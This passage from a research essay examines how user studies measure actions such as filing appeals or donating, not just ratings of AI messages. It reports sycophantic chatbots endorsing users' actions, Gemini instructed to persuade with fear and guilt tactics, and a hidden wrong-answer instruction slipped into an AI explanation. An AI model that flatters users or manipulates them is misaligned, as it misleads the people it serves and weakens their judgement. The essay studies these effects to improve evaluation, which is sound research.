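KFF's figure is a share of claims, while the surveys give shares of people. One patient can have many denied claims in a year and never hear of most of them. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, made up 25 per cent of the reasons insurers gave for denials, and lack of medical necessity made up only 5 per cent. If a clinic corrects a mistake by filing a new claim, the original still counts as denied even when the insurer pays the new one.

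The appeal rate can depend heavily on whether one counts people or claims. Suppose 100 patients each have ten denied claims. Nine of each patient's denials are duplicates or coding errors that the clinic sorts out without telling her. Each patient remembers only the one denial she received, and 15 patients appeal. A survey would correctly show that 15 per cent of people with a denied claim appealed, while the insurer's records would correctly show 15 appeals against 1,000 denied claims, or 1.5 per cent.

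The surveys also differ from each other. In the Commonwealth Fund's survey, most of the people reporting a denial had been refused approval before treatment, while KFF's count excludes such refusals. A patient still waiting for an operation has more reason to challenge the decision than one whose insurer has rejected a small bill. Pollitz and colleagues asked what people had done about their biggest insurance problem, which wasn't necessarily the denied claim.

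Wording probably matters as well. The gap between 84 and 15 per cent in the survey by Pollitz and colleagues shows how many people do something without filing a formal appeal. One man in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups planned to "appeal" by asking his physical therapist to resubmit the request with a better case. He could truthfully tell an interviewer that he had appealed, though the insurer might have no appeal on file.

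People who care about the subject may also be more likely to take part. The Commonwealth Fund's *New Survey* (2026), the press release for the findings, gives response rates of 14.4, 2.5 and 1.5 per cent for the three ways the pollsters found participants. The pollsters weighted the answers to match the adult population, but weighting by characteristics such as age can't fully correct the results if angrier patients were more likely to respond.

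So the gap between 3 in 1,000 and one in two does not measure how much people exaggerate. To measure that, researchers would have to ask patients whether they had appealed and then, with their permission, check the same patients' insurance records.

### Studies of people contesting algorithmic decisions

Research on contesting algorithmic decisions could measure whether people think the process is fair, whether they say they would appeal, or whether they file an appeal. These outcomes can move in different directions. Suppose a benefits office adds a line to its refusal letters saying that a human will review any decision on request. Claimants might rate the process as fairer because this safeguard exists, yet request no more reviews than before. If the office instead explained its refusals more clearly, perceived fairness might rise while appeals fell, because some claimants would accept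 decisions they would otherwise have fought.

Much of the research does not examine appeals. Lyons and colleagues mention a study by Binns and colleagues that tested how the style of an explanation affects people's sense of justice. It measured perceptions of the decision but did not look into contesting it. Lyons and colleagues also found few papers that treated helping people contest a decision as a purpose of explaining it.

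Lyons, Velloso and Miller's own work concerns what a right to contest should involve. For *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), they analysed 65 responses to an Australian government consultation on ethical principles for AI. The respondents disagreed about what contestability means but agreed that it should protect individuals, and they expected the processes for contesting AI decisions to be much the same as for human ones. Most of the responses came from universities and companies, so they reflect the views of organisations that might run an appeals process more than those of people who would need it. *Designing for Contestation* draws a list of design questions from Australian administrative law, such as how the person affected will learn of the decision and what reasons they will be given. Neither paper measured perceived fairness, willingness to appeal or appeals filed.

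West's survey comes closer to measuring actual behaviour, since it asked users what they had done, but it relied on self-reports and had no randomly assigned comparison group. None of these works can show whether a clearer explanation or a simpler form leads more people to appeal.

People who are willing to challenge a decision may still be unable to do so. Lyons and colleagues describe how the school district in Houston, Texas, used an algorithm to evaluate teachers and ended some of their contracts based on its scores. The private company behind the algorithm kept its workings secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. Twelve of them went to court with their union and successfully argued that the secrecy had denied them a meaningful chance to challenge the decision. If a researcher had asked these teachers beforehand whether they would contest a bad score, a "yes" would have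 been sincere. But they could not contest the scores themselves without information that the company refused to release, and few people have a union to help them sue for it.

### Whether people stay silent because the decision was right

A low appeal rate isn't always a problem. Many refusals are correct, and it makes sense for a person to drop her claim when she sees that it fell outside the rules. If that were the main reason people don't appeal, those who said they would and then didn't might have looked at the decision again and changed their minds.

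The laboratory experiments mostly avoid this objection. Woodzicka and LaFrance had asked 39 other women to rate interview questions in advance, and chose three that the women considered harassing. In Amsterdam, the experimenter told participants that the earlier study had frightened and harmed people. An applicant may reasonably have kept quiet because protesting could hurt her chances of getting the job, but that wouldn't mean she thought the questions acceptable.

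Outside the laboratory, it helps to ask people whether they agree with the decision. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators or automated tools had removed one of their posts. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate. People's reasons for not appealing against insurers also have more to do with futility and confusion than with agreement. Most people who stay silent therefore probably disagree with the decision, but they may be wrong, since people are biased judges of their own posts and medical bills.

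Success rates alone don't show how often unappealed decisions are wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. In KFF's data, insurers upheld their original decision in 66 per cent of appeals and changed it in about a third. If people appeal their strongest cases, the decisions they leave alone will more often be correct. But if the people who appeal are mainly those with time, money or stubbornness, the unappealed decisions could be just as faulty as the appealed ones.

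A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) states that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, had overturned more than three quarters of the platforms' decisions. But Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that many of its rulings are default decisions, in which the user wins without anyone judging the post because the platform failed to send the disputed content. Similarly, an insurer that upholds its own denial hasn't shown that the denial was correct. Patients can sometimes appeal to an independent reviewer, but they did so for only about 4 per cent of upheld denials, and the published data are too incomplete to show how often they won.

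Duplicates also make success rates harder to interpret. *Report Appeals*, published by WordPress.com's parent company Automattic, lists 43 per cent of user appeals as approved, 39 per cent as rejected and 19 per cent as duplicates. Leaving out the duplicates would raise the approval rate to 52 per cent without changing any of the company's decisions.

Insurers issue so many denials that even rare mistakes would matter. If only 1 per cent of the denials that nobody appealed in 2024 were wrong, that would be about 850,000 mistakes, more than three times the number of appeals. The 1 per cent is invented, and many such mistakes would involve small sums or get fixed in other ways. But the example shows that most decisions not to appeal can be reasonable even if most people with a good case don't appeal.

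Researchers could test the objection directly by having independent experts review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. They could also make appealing easier for some people and see whether the extra appeals succeed. A change in Connecticut hints at what might happen. The state made insurers put a plain notice about its assistance program on the front page of every denial. Pollitz and colleagues report that more people then reached the program, so some people seem to have stayed silent earlier because they didn't know about it. But this wasn't a randomised comparison, and being referred to a program is not the same as filing an appeal.

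In a randomised version, researchers might take 1,000 people with a refused claim and offer a random half of them help with the form. If 100 people appealed and 40 won in the group without help, and 150 appealed and 58 won in the group with help, the help would have produced 50 extra appeals and 18 extra wins. About 36 per cent of the extra appeals would have succeeded, compared with 40 per cent of those filed unaided, so the people who appealed only because of the help would have had cases almost as good as those of the people who appealed without it. If only one or two of the extra appeals had succeeded, these people would have seemed right not to appeal on their own.

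The help might also improve appeals that people would have filed anyway, which would make the extra appeals look stronger than they were. To limit this, the researchers could offer only a reminder of the deadline and a stamped envelope, since neither changes the appeal's content.

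## Messages that challenge the user: low ratings and real effects

People can also act on a message they dislike. Suppose the woman whose disability claim was refused does not plan to appeal. Her agent tells her that she is giving up too easily, because the office seems to have overlooked her doctor's report. She finds this pushy and rates the reply 3 out of 7. That evening she rereads the letter, sees that the agent was right and files an appeal. A developer who looked only at her rating might remove the message, even though it led her to appeal.

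The best evidence that messages can get low ratings and still have real effects comes from experiments where people make decisions with advice from an AI system. These experiments record choices on a screen rather than appeals or complaints, but the choices have right answers, so researchers can check whether the version people liked more also led to better decisions.

### Explanations that people preferred

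In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI system recommended an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. Of the 102 participants, 65 also saw explanations. For half the meals, the system listed the main ingredients it had recognised. For the other half, it showed four photographs of plates it had classed as similar, and people had to work out themselves what the plates had in common.

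Overall, 63 per cent of people preferred the ingredient lists to the photographs, 65 per cent trusted them more and 68 per cent found them more helpful. When the system was right, people were about as accurate with lists (81 per cent) as with photographs (78 per cent). When it was wrong, they answered correctly 48 per cent of the time with lists and 63 per cent with photographs. Each question had only two possible answers, so the rest of the time they followed the system's mistake.

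Over all 24 meals, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations. The popular explanation did worse only when the system made a mistake, but that is when people most need an explanation.

People's preferences also changed with the task. A separate group of 183 people saw the true fat content and had to predict what the system would decide, and 62 per cent preferred the photographs. Eight of 11 people who did the original task while thinking aloud also preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made these 11 examine the explanations more closely. A developer who interviews users while they work may therefore record preferences that ordinary users don't share.

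### Making people think before they follow the advice

A year later, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to reduce over-reliance, or following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. The simulated AI system was again wrong a quarter of the time.

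Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately. Three others were meant to make people think first. In one, people had to click a button to see the advice, and in another they had to wait 30 seconds for it. In the third, they gave their own answer before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. Strictly speaking, only this last design produces challenging messages, because the advice can contradict an answer the person has already given.

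The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove, and how they rated the system on scales from 1 to 5.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" | Not applicable | 3.91 | 3.72 |
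| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The designs that made people think first cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points, measured by what people chose rather than what they said. But these participants still did worse than people who had no AI on questions where the AI's advice was wrong. They also seem to have resisted some good advice. The averages imply that they got about 67 per cent of the questions right when the AI was correct, compared with about 72 per cent for people who saw the advice immediately.

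According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The averages support a weaker claim. People found these designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The least popular option was having no AI at all.

People who trusted a system more, or were keener to use it, tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, which is better evidence for a conflict. This might partly reflect differences between people, since someone who rarely checks advice may both like the system and follow its wrong advice, whatever the design.

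Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found a similar correlation among 136 people who answered questions about short texts with an AI's help. Those who trusted the AI more, and those who were more satisfied with its explanations, generally scored lower. However, the researchers had set the AI to be right only half the time, which makes distrust unusually useful. The result is therefore weak evidence of how trust would relate to performance with a reliable system.

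### What people rate when they barely read an explanation

People may not read an explanation closely enough to judge it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. About three quarters also saw an explanation, presented as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

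Participants spent about half as long (54 per cent) on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, in a case where the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, and 87 per cent missed it. Participants seem to have skimmed explanations that contained nothing they needed. They were not simply careless, since quick decisions were about as accurate as slow ones.

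The analysis covers time and choices, so any conclusion about ratings is an inference. People who barely read an explanation probably rate it by whether it agrees with them or how professional it looks.

If people who already agree with a message skim it and rate it highly, average ratings could hide large differences in quality. Suppose researchers compare a careful explanation of a benefits decision with a sloppy one, and 80 of every 100 claimants already agree with the conclusion. Those 80 skim either version and score it 6 out of 7. The other 20 read closely and give the careful version a 6 and the sloppy one a 3. The averages are then 6 and 5.4, so a three-point difference among the close readers shrinks to 0.6. The researchers could avoid this by asking claimants for their own view first, then reporting ratings separately for those whose view the explanation contradicted.

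Participants switched to the AI's answer in 43 per cent of the cases where it contradicted them, and accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent for first choices to 72.3 per cent for final ones. But switching did not always improve their decisions. They switched 34 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 48 per cent when it was right. Among people with no experience of AI, the written explanations were almost as persuasive for wrong suggestions (73 per cent switched) as for right ones (77 per cent).

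### Agreeable chatbots and the willingness to make amends

Studies of sycophancy compare messages that agree with people and messages that challenge them about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Only 800 talked with a chatbot. The other 1,605 read about a conflict, imagined that they were the person in the wrong, and read a single reply.

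Each of the 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as a time when they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The other challenged the user, with instructions to treat those actions as unreasonable and unjustified.

| Outcome of the live chat | Type of measure | Agreeable version compared with disapproving version |
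|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | Belief | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Stated intention | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | Rating | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model | Rating | 8 to 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | Stated intention | 13% higher |

People rated the disapproving version lower but were more willing to make amends afterwards. Its quality score was still about 5 out of 7, as calculated from the percentages.

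The evidence on making amends is also weaker than it may sound, because all three questions were about what the participant "should" do, for example whether she should apologise (the wording is in the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People often agree that they should apologise without planning to do it.

The closest these experiments came to measuring behaviour was asking people who had read about a conflict to write a letter to the other person in it. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault when the AI had disapproved, compared with 50 per cent when it had agreed. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but the conflict was imagined, and the experiments did not record whether anyone apologised to a real person.

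Differences in willingness to repair were also larger with the written conflicts (28 and 21 per cent) than in the live chats about real conflicts (10 per cent). The experiments differed in other ways, but this suggests that effects found in imagined situations may be smaller in real ones.

Without a neutral comparison group, the results can't show whether agreement made people less willing to make amends, disapproval made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include one because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the two versions is still useful to a developer choosing between them, but it doesn't prove that flattery leaves people worse off than no conversation at all.

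One of the experiments with written conflicts separates ratings from influence more directly. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although all the replies came from an AI. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower and trusted it less. But the supposed source did not significantly affect how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

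### AI devil's advocates in group decisions

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option so that a group has to examine it. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model took this role, arguing against either another AI's recommendation or the majority of a group.

A language model may improve a group's decisions by facilitating its discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) reached the correct decision without an AI facilitator, compared with 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with each of the two versions tested. Because the comparison is with groups that had no facilitator, it doesn't show whether arguing against the favoured option would be enough to improve decisions.

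Ratings of such a system can depend on a person's position in the group. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared a counterargument design with a mediation design in groups of senior and junior members. Seniors rated the decision-making process well in every condition. Juniors became less satisfied with it under the mediation design, and the counterargument design supported their participation better. Averaging everyone's ratings would partly hide the dissatisfaction of the juniors, whom the system was supposed to help.

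Interviews in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) add that a junior member felt less isolated because the AI also disagreed with the group. But the paper describes the AI's effect on decisions as subtle. Another junior member thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy. (The remark about isolation appears almost word for word in both papers, so they may describe the same sessions and shouldn't count as two independent findings.)

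Some of these participants welcomed an AI that disagreed, while others found it tiring, and it had only a modest influence on the outcome. The large improvement in accuracy comes from a different experiment. Together, the two studies show that dissent from an AI can be unpopular and that AI facilitation can help groups, but they don't show that the unpopular messages produced the better decisions.

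### What happens when developers train on ratings

Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of the chatbots' replies. In a simple version, people choose between two replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more like the chosen ones. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer a reply telling the woman that she has already done all she could, and 45 prefer one urging her to appeal. Training on these choices would push the model towards the first reply, even if the second would lead many more people to appeal. The appeals happen weeks later, so they never enter the training data.

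Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already moved models towards appeasing users. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave more thumbs up to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs or judgements, which points to the same danger. Neither result shows how much of the problem comes from ratings, since a model can also learn to flatter from the text it was first trained on.

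People may turn against flattery once they notice it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash against its sycophancy. But flattery is hard to notice within a single conversation. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Developers who rely on ratings would therefore need another check, such as asking users again after the outcome is known or measuring what users did.

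### Whether disliked messages drive users away

A developer might answer that a challenging agent can't help anyone who has stopped using it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* suggests that too much challenge could overload the group, lower satisfaction, and make people lose the motivation to keep using the AI. This model is hypothetical, but the junior member who wanted to save energy makes it believable.

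How much this matters depends on how many people leave. If those who leave get no further benefit, the effect on a later decision is:

effect across everyone who started = share still using the agent × effect on those who still use it

In an invented example, a blunt agent raises the share of people who contest a wrong refusal by 15 percentage points, and a gentle one raises it by 8. If 95 per cent of people keep using the gentle agent, its effect across everyone who started is 7.6 points. The blunt agent's effect would be about the same if half its users left (7.5 points), and much larger if only a fifth did (12 points). The blunt agent's effect would be smaller than this if the people who left switched to a chatbot that discouraged them from appealing.

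There is little evidence on how many users would leave. In the live chats, people's average stated likelihood of using the model again, measured after one conversation, was 13 per cent higher with the agreeable version. This figure doesn't show how many users stopped using the other version. People who say they wouldn't return may still return, especially if the agent is free or their employer requires it.

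Whether people keep using an agent also matters less when one message is enough. If the woman files her appeal and then deletes the agent, she has still appealed. For an agent meant to be used for months, researchers would have to count the outcomes of everyone assigned to it, including those who quit. Otherwise, a blunt agent could look more effective than it was, because the results would leave out people who quit because it annoyed them.

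## How to measure action in a user study

Researchers who want to make a claim about behaviour should choose the action before they write the survey. For the refused disability claim, they could plan the study in this order:

1. Name the action the claim is about. "The message helps people stand up for themselves" is too vague to test. "People with a refused claim file an appeal within a month" is specific about who has to do what, and by when.
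2. Choose the nearest action that they can observe safely. The office's own list of appeals is best. If the office won't share it, they could ask people to upload a copy of the appeal they sent.
3. Give the action a real cost in time, money or effort. If a single click sends a ready-made appeal, the study removes most of what stops people in real life.
4. Record completion, not agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they counted only finished petition signatures.
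5. Set the order of the questions, because asking people what they intend to do can change what they do.
6. Follow up for as long as the action takes. An appeal with a one-month deadline needs at least a month.
7. Debrief participants, which means telling them afterwards what was false or hidden, and checking that they understood.

### The tasks in Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of persuading the participant to favour one option. In one of the two conditions with the model, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The comparison group read the one-sided information cards.

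After giving their final view, participants faced the in-principle and monetary tasks, which differed by domain.

| | In-principle task | Monetary task | What the researchers invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Agree to sign an anonymous petition that matched their final view | Donate some or all of a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 to a campaigning charity | The charities |
| Finance | Ask to discuss their investment plan with a professional adviser | Stake some or all of an extra £1 or $1 on the plan, which could double or halve it | The funds, and the market replay that would supposedly decide the result |
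| Health | Ask to consult a health adviser about the supplement they preferred | Give up some or all of a bonus for a trial of three to seven days | The supplements |

(For the finance task in India, the paper gives the extra bonus as ₹180 in one place and ₹60 in another.)

The in-principle tasks measure commitment, because participants only had to express interest. The monetary tasks come closer to observed action, since participants believed they were parting with money. The researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window so that they wouldn't discover that a charity didn't exist. This kept the task believable, but it also stopped them from checking what the model had told them, as did the ban on web searches in the quiz experiment.

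The table below gives the odds ratios from the paper's appendix. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common after a conversation with the model than after reading the cards. An asterisk marks results statistically distinguishable from 1. "Flipped" means a participant crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model or cards favoured. "Strengthened" means a participant who was neutral or already on that side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

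| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Goal and tactics | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Goal and tactics | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| In-principle task | Goal and tactics | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
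| Monetary task | Goal and tactics | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

Talking with the AI changed beliefs in all three domains, though the health results are mixed. The model with tactics flipped more health beliefs than the cards did, but the model with only a goal strengthened fewer than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were narrower. The conversations raised in-principle commitment only in public policy and monetary commitment only in finance, and had no clear effect on either in health.

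Odds ratios can make an effect look larger than it is. The odds of agreeing to sign are the number of people who agreed divided by the number who didn't. With the model that used tactics, 481 people agreed to sign a petition on the model's side and 712 didn't, for odds of 0.68. With the cards, 409 agreed and 809 didn't, for odds of 0.51. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 1.34. But the share who agreed rose from 33.6 to 40.3 per cent, a treatment effect of about 7 percentage points. In the finance task, 62 per cent staked money after talking with the same version of the model, compared with 52 per cent after the cards.

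The choice of task may explain some of the null results. The conversations about finance had the largest effects on belief but no clear effect on requests for an adviser. Someone who finds the AI convincing may see less need for a human adviser, so a more persuasive message could reduce these requests. Researchers should prefer actions that a successful message can affect in only one direction.

The action measured should also match the message's purpose. In public policy, the paper counts only petitions and donations that support the model's side. In finance, it counts people who staked money on their chosen plan, even if the model had recommended a different one. The finance result could therefore partly reflect participants' greater confidence after a long conversation, whichever plan they chose.

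Neither ratings nor the model's use of tactics would have been a good substitute for these tasks. Participants rated the model's helpfulness at about 4.2 out of 5 in public policy and 4.0 in finance, although it changed beliefs much more in finance. In the public policy conversations, 30 per cent of replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, compared with 9 per cent when they hadn't. Yet about the same share of people agreed to sign (40 and 39 per cent), and 15 per cent donated in both cases.

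### How many participants an action needs

The model with only a goal had the same odds ratio, 1.25, for petitions and for donations in public policy, but only the petition result was statistically significant. About 12 per cent of the comparison group donated, while 34 per cent agreed to sign, and an odds ratio is harder to estimate precisely when few people act. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the conversations affected donations.

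Researchers can work out beforehand how many people they need. They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of a given size (the power). If p₁ is the share who act in one group and p₂ the share in the other, an approximate formula is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

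The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Suppose a challenging message raises the share of people who say they will appeal from 40 to 60 per cent:

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.20² ≈ 95 people per group

Now suppose the same message raises the share who do appeal from 8 to 11 per cent:

7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0979) / 0.03² ≈ 1,500 people per group

The second study needs about 16 times as many people, mainly because the formula squares the difference between the groups. Detecting a small difference therefore takes far more people.

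If researchers recruited 95 people per group and counted appeals, they would expect about eight in one group and ten in the other. They would have roughly a one in ten chance of a significant result, even though the message works. They might then report that the message "changed intentions but not behaviour", when they had little chance of detecting a change in behaviour.

In public policy, Akbulut and colleagues observed a rise in donations from 12.1 to 14.7 per cent, with about 1,200 people per group. By the same formula, a study would need about 2,700 per group to detect a rise of that size.

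Researchers with a smaller budget could count an earlier step, such as starting the appeal form. If the message raised the share of people who start the form from 25 to 31 per cent, they would need only about 875 people per group. But they could then claim only that the message led more people to start an appeal, since the extra people who start the form may not finish it.

They should also allow for participants who drop out. If they rely on participants to return and report what they did, and a fifth don't, they need to recruit about 1,870 per group to end up with 1,500. Using the office's records would avoid this loss, if participants agree at the start to let researchers check those records.

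### How asking a question can change behaviour

A survey can affect the action it is supposed to predict. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, or the mere-measurement effect. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) describes an early demonstration by Sherman. When he asked people whether they would volunteer three hours for the American Cancer Society, 48 per cent said they would. Later, 31 per cent of them agreed to volunteer, compared with 4 per cent of people he hadn't asked. People overestimated how much they would help, but being asked also seems to have made them more likely to volunteer.

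In their first experiment, Williams and colleagues asked some marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the next week, and asked the others how likely they were to eat fatty food. Each group served as the comparison group for the other, so everyone answered a question. A week later, 205 of the 232 students returned and reported what they had done.

| Times in the past week | Not asked about it | Asked, no sponsor named | Asked by a medical or dental association | Asked by a trade association |
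|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flossed | 6.4 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Ate fatty food | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The trade associations were fictitious groups of dental-product makers and fruit growers, who stood to profit if people changed their behaviour. When one of them appeared as the sponsor, the effect on fatty food was no longer significant and the effect on flossing reversed. Williams and colleagues attribute this to suspicion, because a separate group of students thought those versions of the question were much more intended to persuade. An AI company that asks its users whether they will follow its agent's advice could provoke the same reaction.

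These results are old and come from students' own reports, so the question may have changed what students said as well as what they did. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to what would happen with benefit appeals. But the possibility that asking a question changes behaviour is serious enough to test, and random assignment makes that easy.

In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 6,000 people with a refused claim to four groups of 1,500. Half get a plain summary of the refusal letter and half get a challenging message. Within each half, one group then answers "How likely are you to appeal?" and the other answers an unrelated question of the same length. A month later, the researchers check who appealed:

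| | Unrelated question | Question about appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 8% | 12% |
| Challenging message | 11% | 13% |
| Treatment effect of the message | 3 points | 1 point |

The question alone raised appeals by 4 points among people who had read the summary. Since it had already reminded them that they could appeal, the message added less. If the researchers had asked everyone, they would have concluded that the message hardly worked. The 3-point effect is the better guide for a developer, because people using the agent at home don't get a survey afterwards. In other cases the question might increase the message's effect, for example by making people commit to a plan while the arguments are fresh in their minds.

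Researchers need many more participants to show that the question changed the message's effect than to show that the message had an effect. In this example, even 6,000 people would be too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between 3 points and 1 point. Researchers with a limited budget could leave the intention question out of the main experiment and put it to a separate sample that sees the same messages. They could then estimate the average effects on intentions and on actions, but they couldn't tell whether the people who said they would appeal were the ones who did.

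When the action happens during the session, researchers can also vary whether it comes before or after the self-report. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed people appeals for cancer charities written by humans or by a language model, and randomised whether participants rated the appeals before or after deciding how much to donate. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't vary the order because they chose which petition to show based on the participant's final view. Everyone, including the cards group, had therefore just stated a position before deciding whether to sign. The comparison between groups is still fair, but the share of people who agreed to sign might have been lower if they hadn't been asked for their view first.

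### What a later self-report can establish

Many actions happen after the session and leave no record that researchers can get, but researchers can ask people later what they did. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

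About 95 per cent of participants completed both the first session and the follow-up, helped by a higher hourly rate for the follow-up, and the drop-out rate was similar across the groups. So the 75.6 per cent doesn't come from a small group of unusually keen participants who came back.

It is harder to say how much behaviour changed. In the comparison group, where the chatbot's advice was mostly about hobbies, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed it. The gap of 16 percentage points doesn't measure how many people acted because of the advice, since the two groups got advice about different things. A man who talked about his health may already have planned to start walking to work, and could truthfully report following the advice to walk more. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need a third group who describe the same kinds of problem, get no advice, and later report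 whether they took the steps the chatbot would have recommended.

Comparisons between people who got similar advice are more useful. Luettgau and colleagues gave the model personal details about a random half of the people who discussed a problem. Of these, 77.7 per cent later said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6 per cent of the others. If both halves exaggerated equally, the 4-point difference reflects a real difference in behaviour. But people who got personalised advice may have liked it more and so been readier to say they had followed it.

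People who said in the first session that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had. Their intentions may have led to action, but people who wanted to seem consistent would give the same two answers. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge the usual weaknesses of self-reports. Participants who said they had followed the advice also rated it about one point higher on a 5-point scale for making them feel better. The difference was the same among people who had only discussed hobbies, so some participants may answer every question positively.

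More than 60 per cent reported following even the advice that a language model had classed as high-stakes, meaning hard to reverse, consequential or time-consuming. The question leaves room for interpretation, because someone the chatbot advised to change career might count an afternoon spent updating a CV as following the advice.

More specific questions would help, such as "Did you send the appeal form, and on what date?" Researchers could also check a random sample of the answers. Suppose 75.6 per cent of claimants say they appealed, and the office's records confirm this for 150 of a random 200 of them. The true share would then be about 57 per cent (75.6 × 0.75), assuming that those who said they hadn't appealed were right. By checking each message's recipients separately, researchers could also see whether one message led people to exaggerate more.

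### Harm and debriefing

An experiment can't always include the action that matters most. In the invented trial with 900 claimants, the false message that appeals never succeed cut appeals from 75 to 45. If a third of the 30 missing appeals would have succeeded, ten people would have lost support they were entitled to. Running this trial on real claimants would be unethical, however useful the result.

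Akbulut and colleagues faced the same limit. They argue that researchers can't defend causing real harm to participants, so they used small sums and invented products instead. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. In the advice trial, the model gave real advice about real problems, so Luettgau and colleagues had an automated filter check each reply and replace any that it flagged as harmful. From a later manual review, they estimate that without the filter about 1 per cent of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Because of the filter, the trial can't show how readily people follow harmful advice.

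To study a deceptive message about appeals, researchers could create a dispute within the experiment. They might promise participants £5 for a 20-minute task, then refuse to pay for a reason that contradicts the written rules. An AI agent would tell some participants that appeals never succeed, and everyone could write a one-page appeal. The researchers would count the finished appeals, then pay everyone in full and explain what happened. Participants would face a real loss and have to make an effort to appeal, but only for about an hour. Even this could distress people who depend on such work for their income, so the study should require a review board's approval, and participants should be able to stop at any time without losing money.

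With real claimants, it is safer to test messages that are true. For example, researchers could compare a plain summary with an accurate challenging message. After counting early appeals, they could give the summary group the challenging message too, before the deadline.

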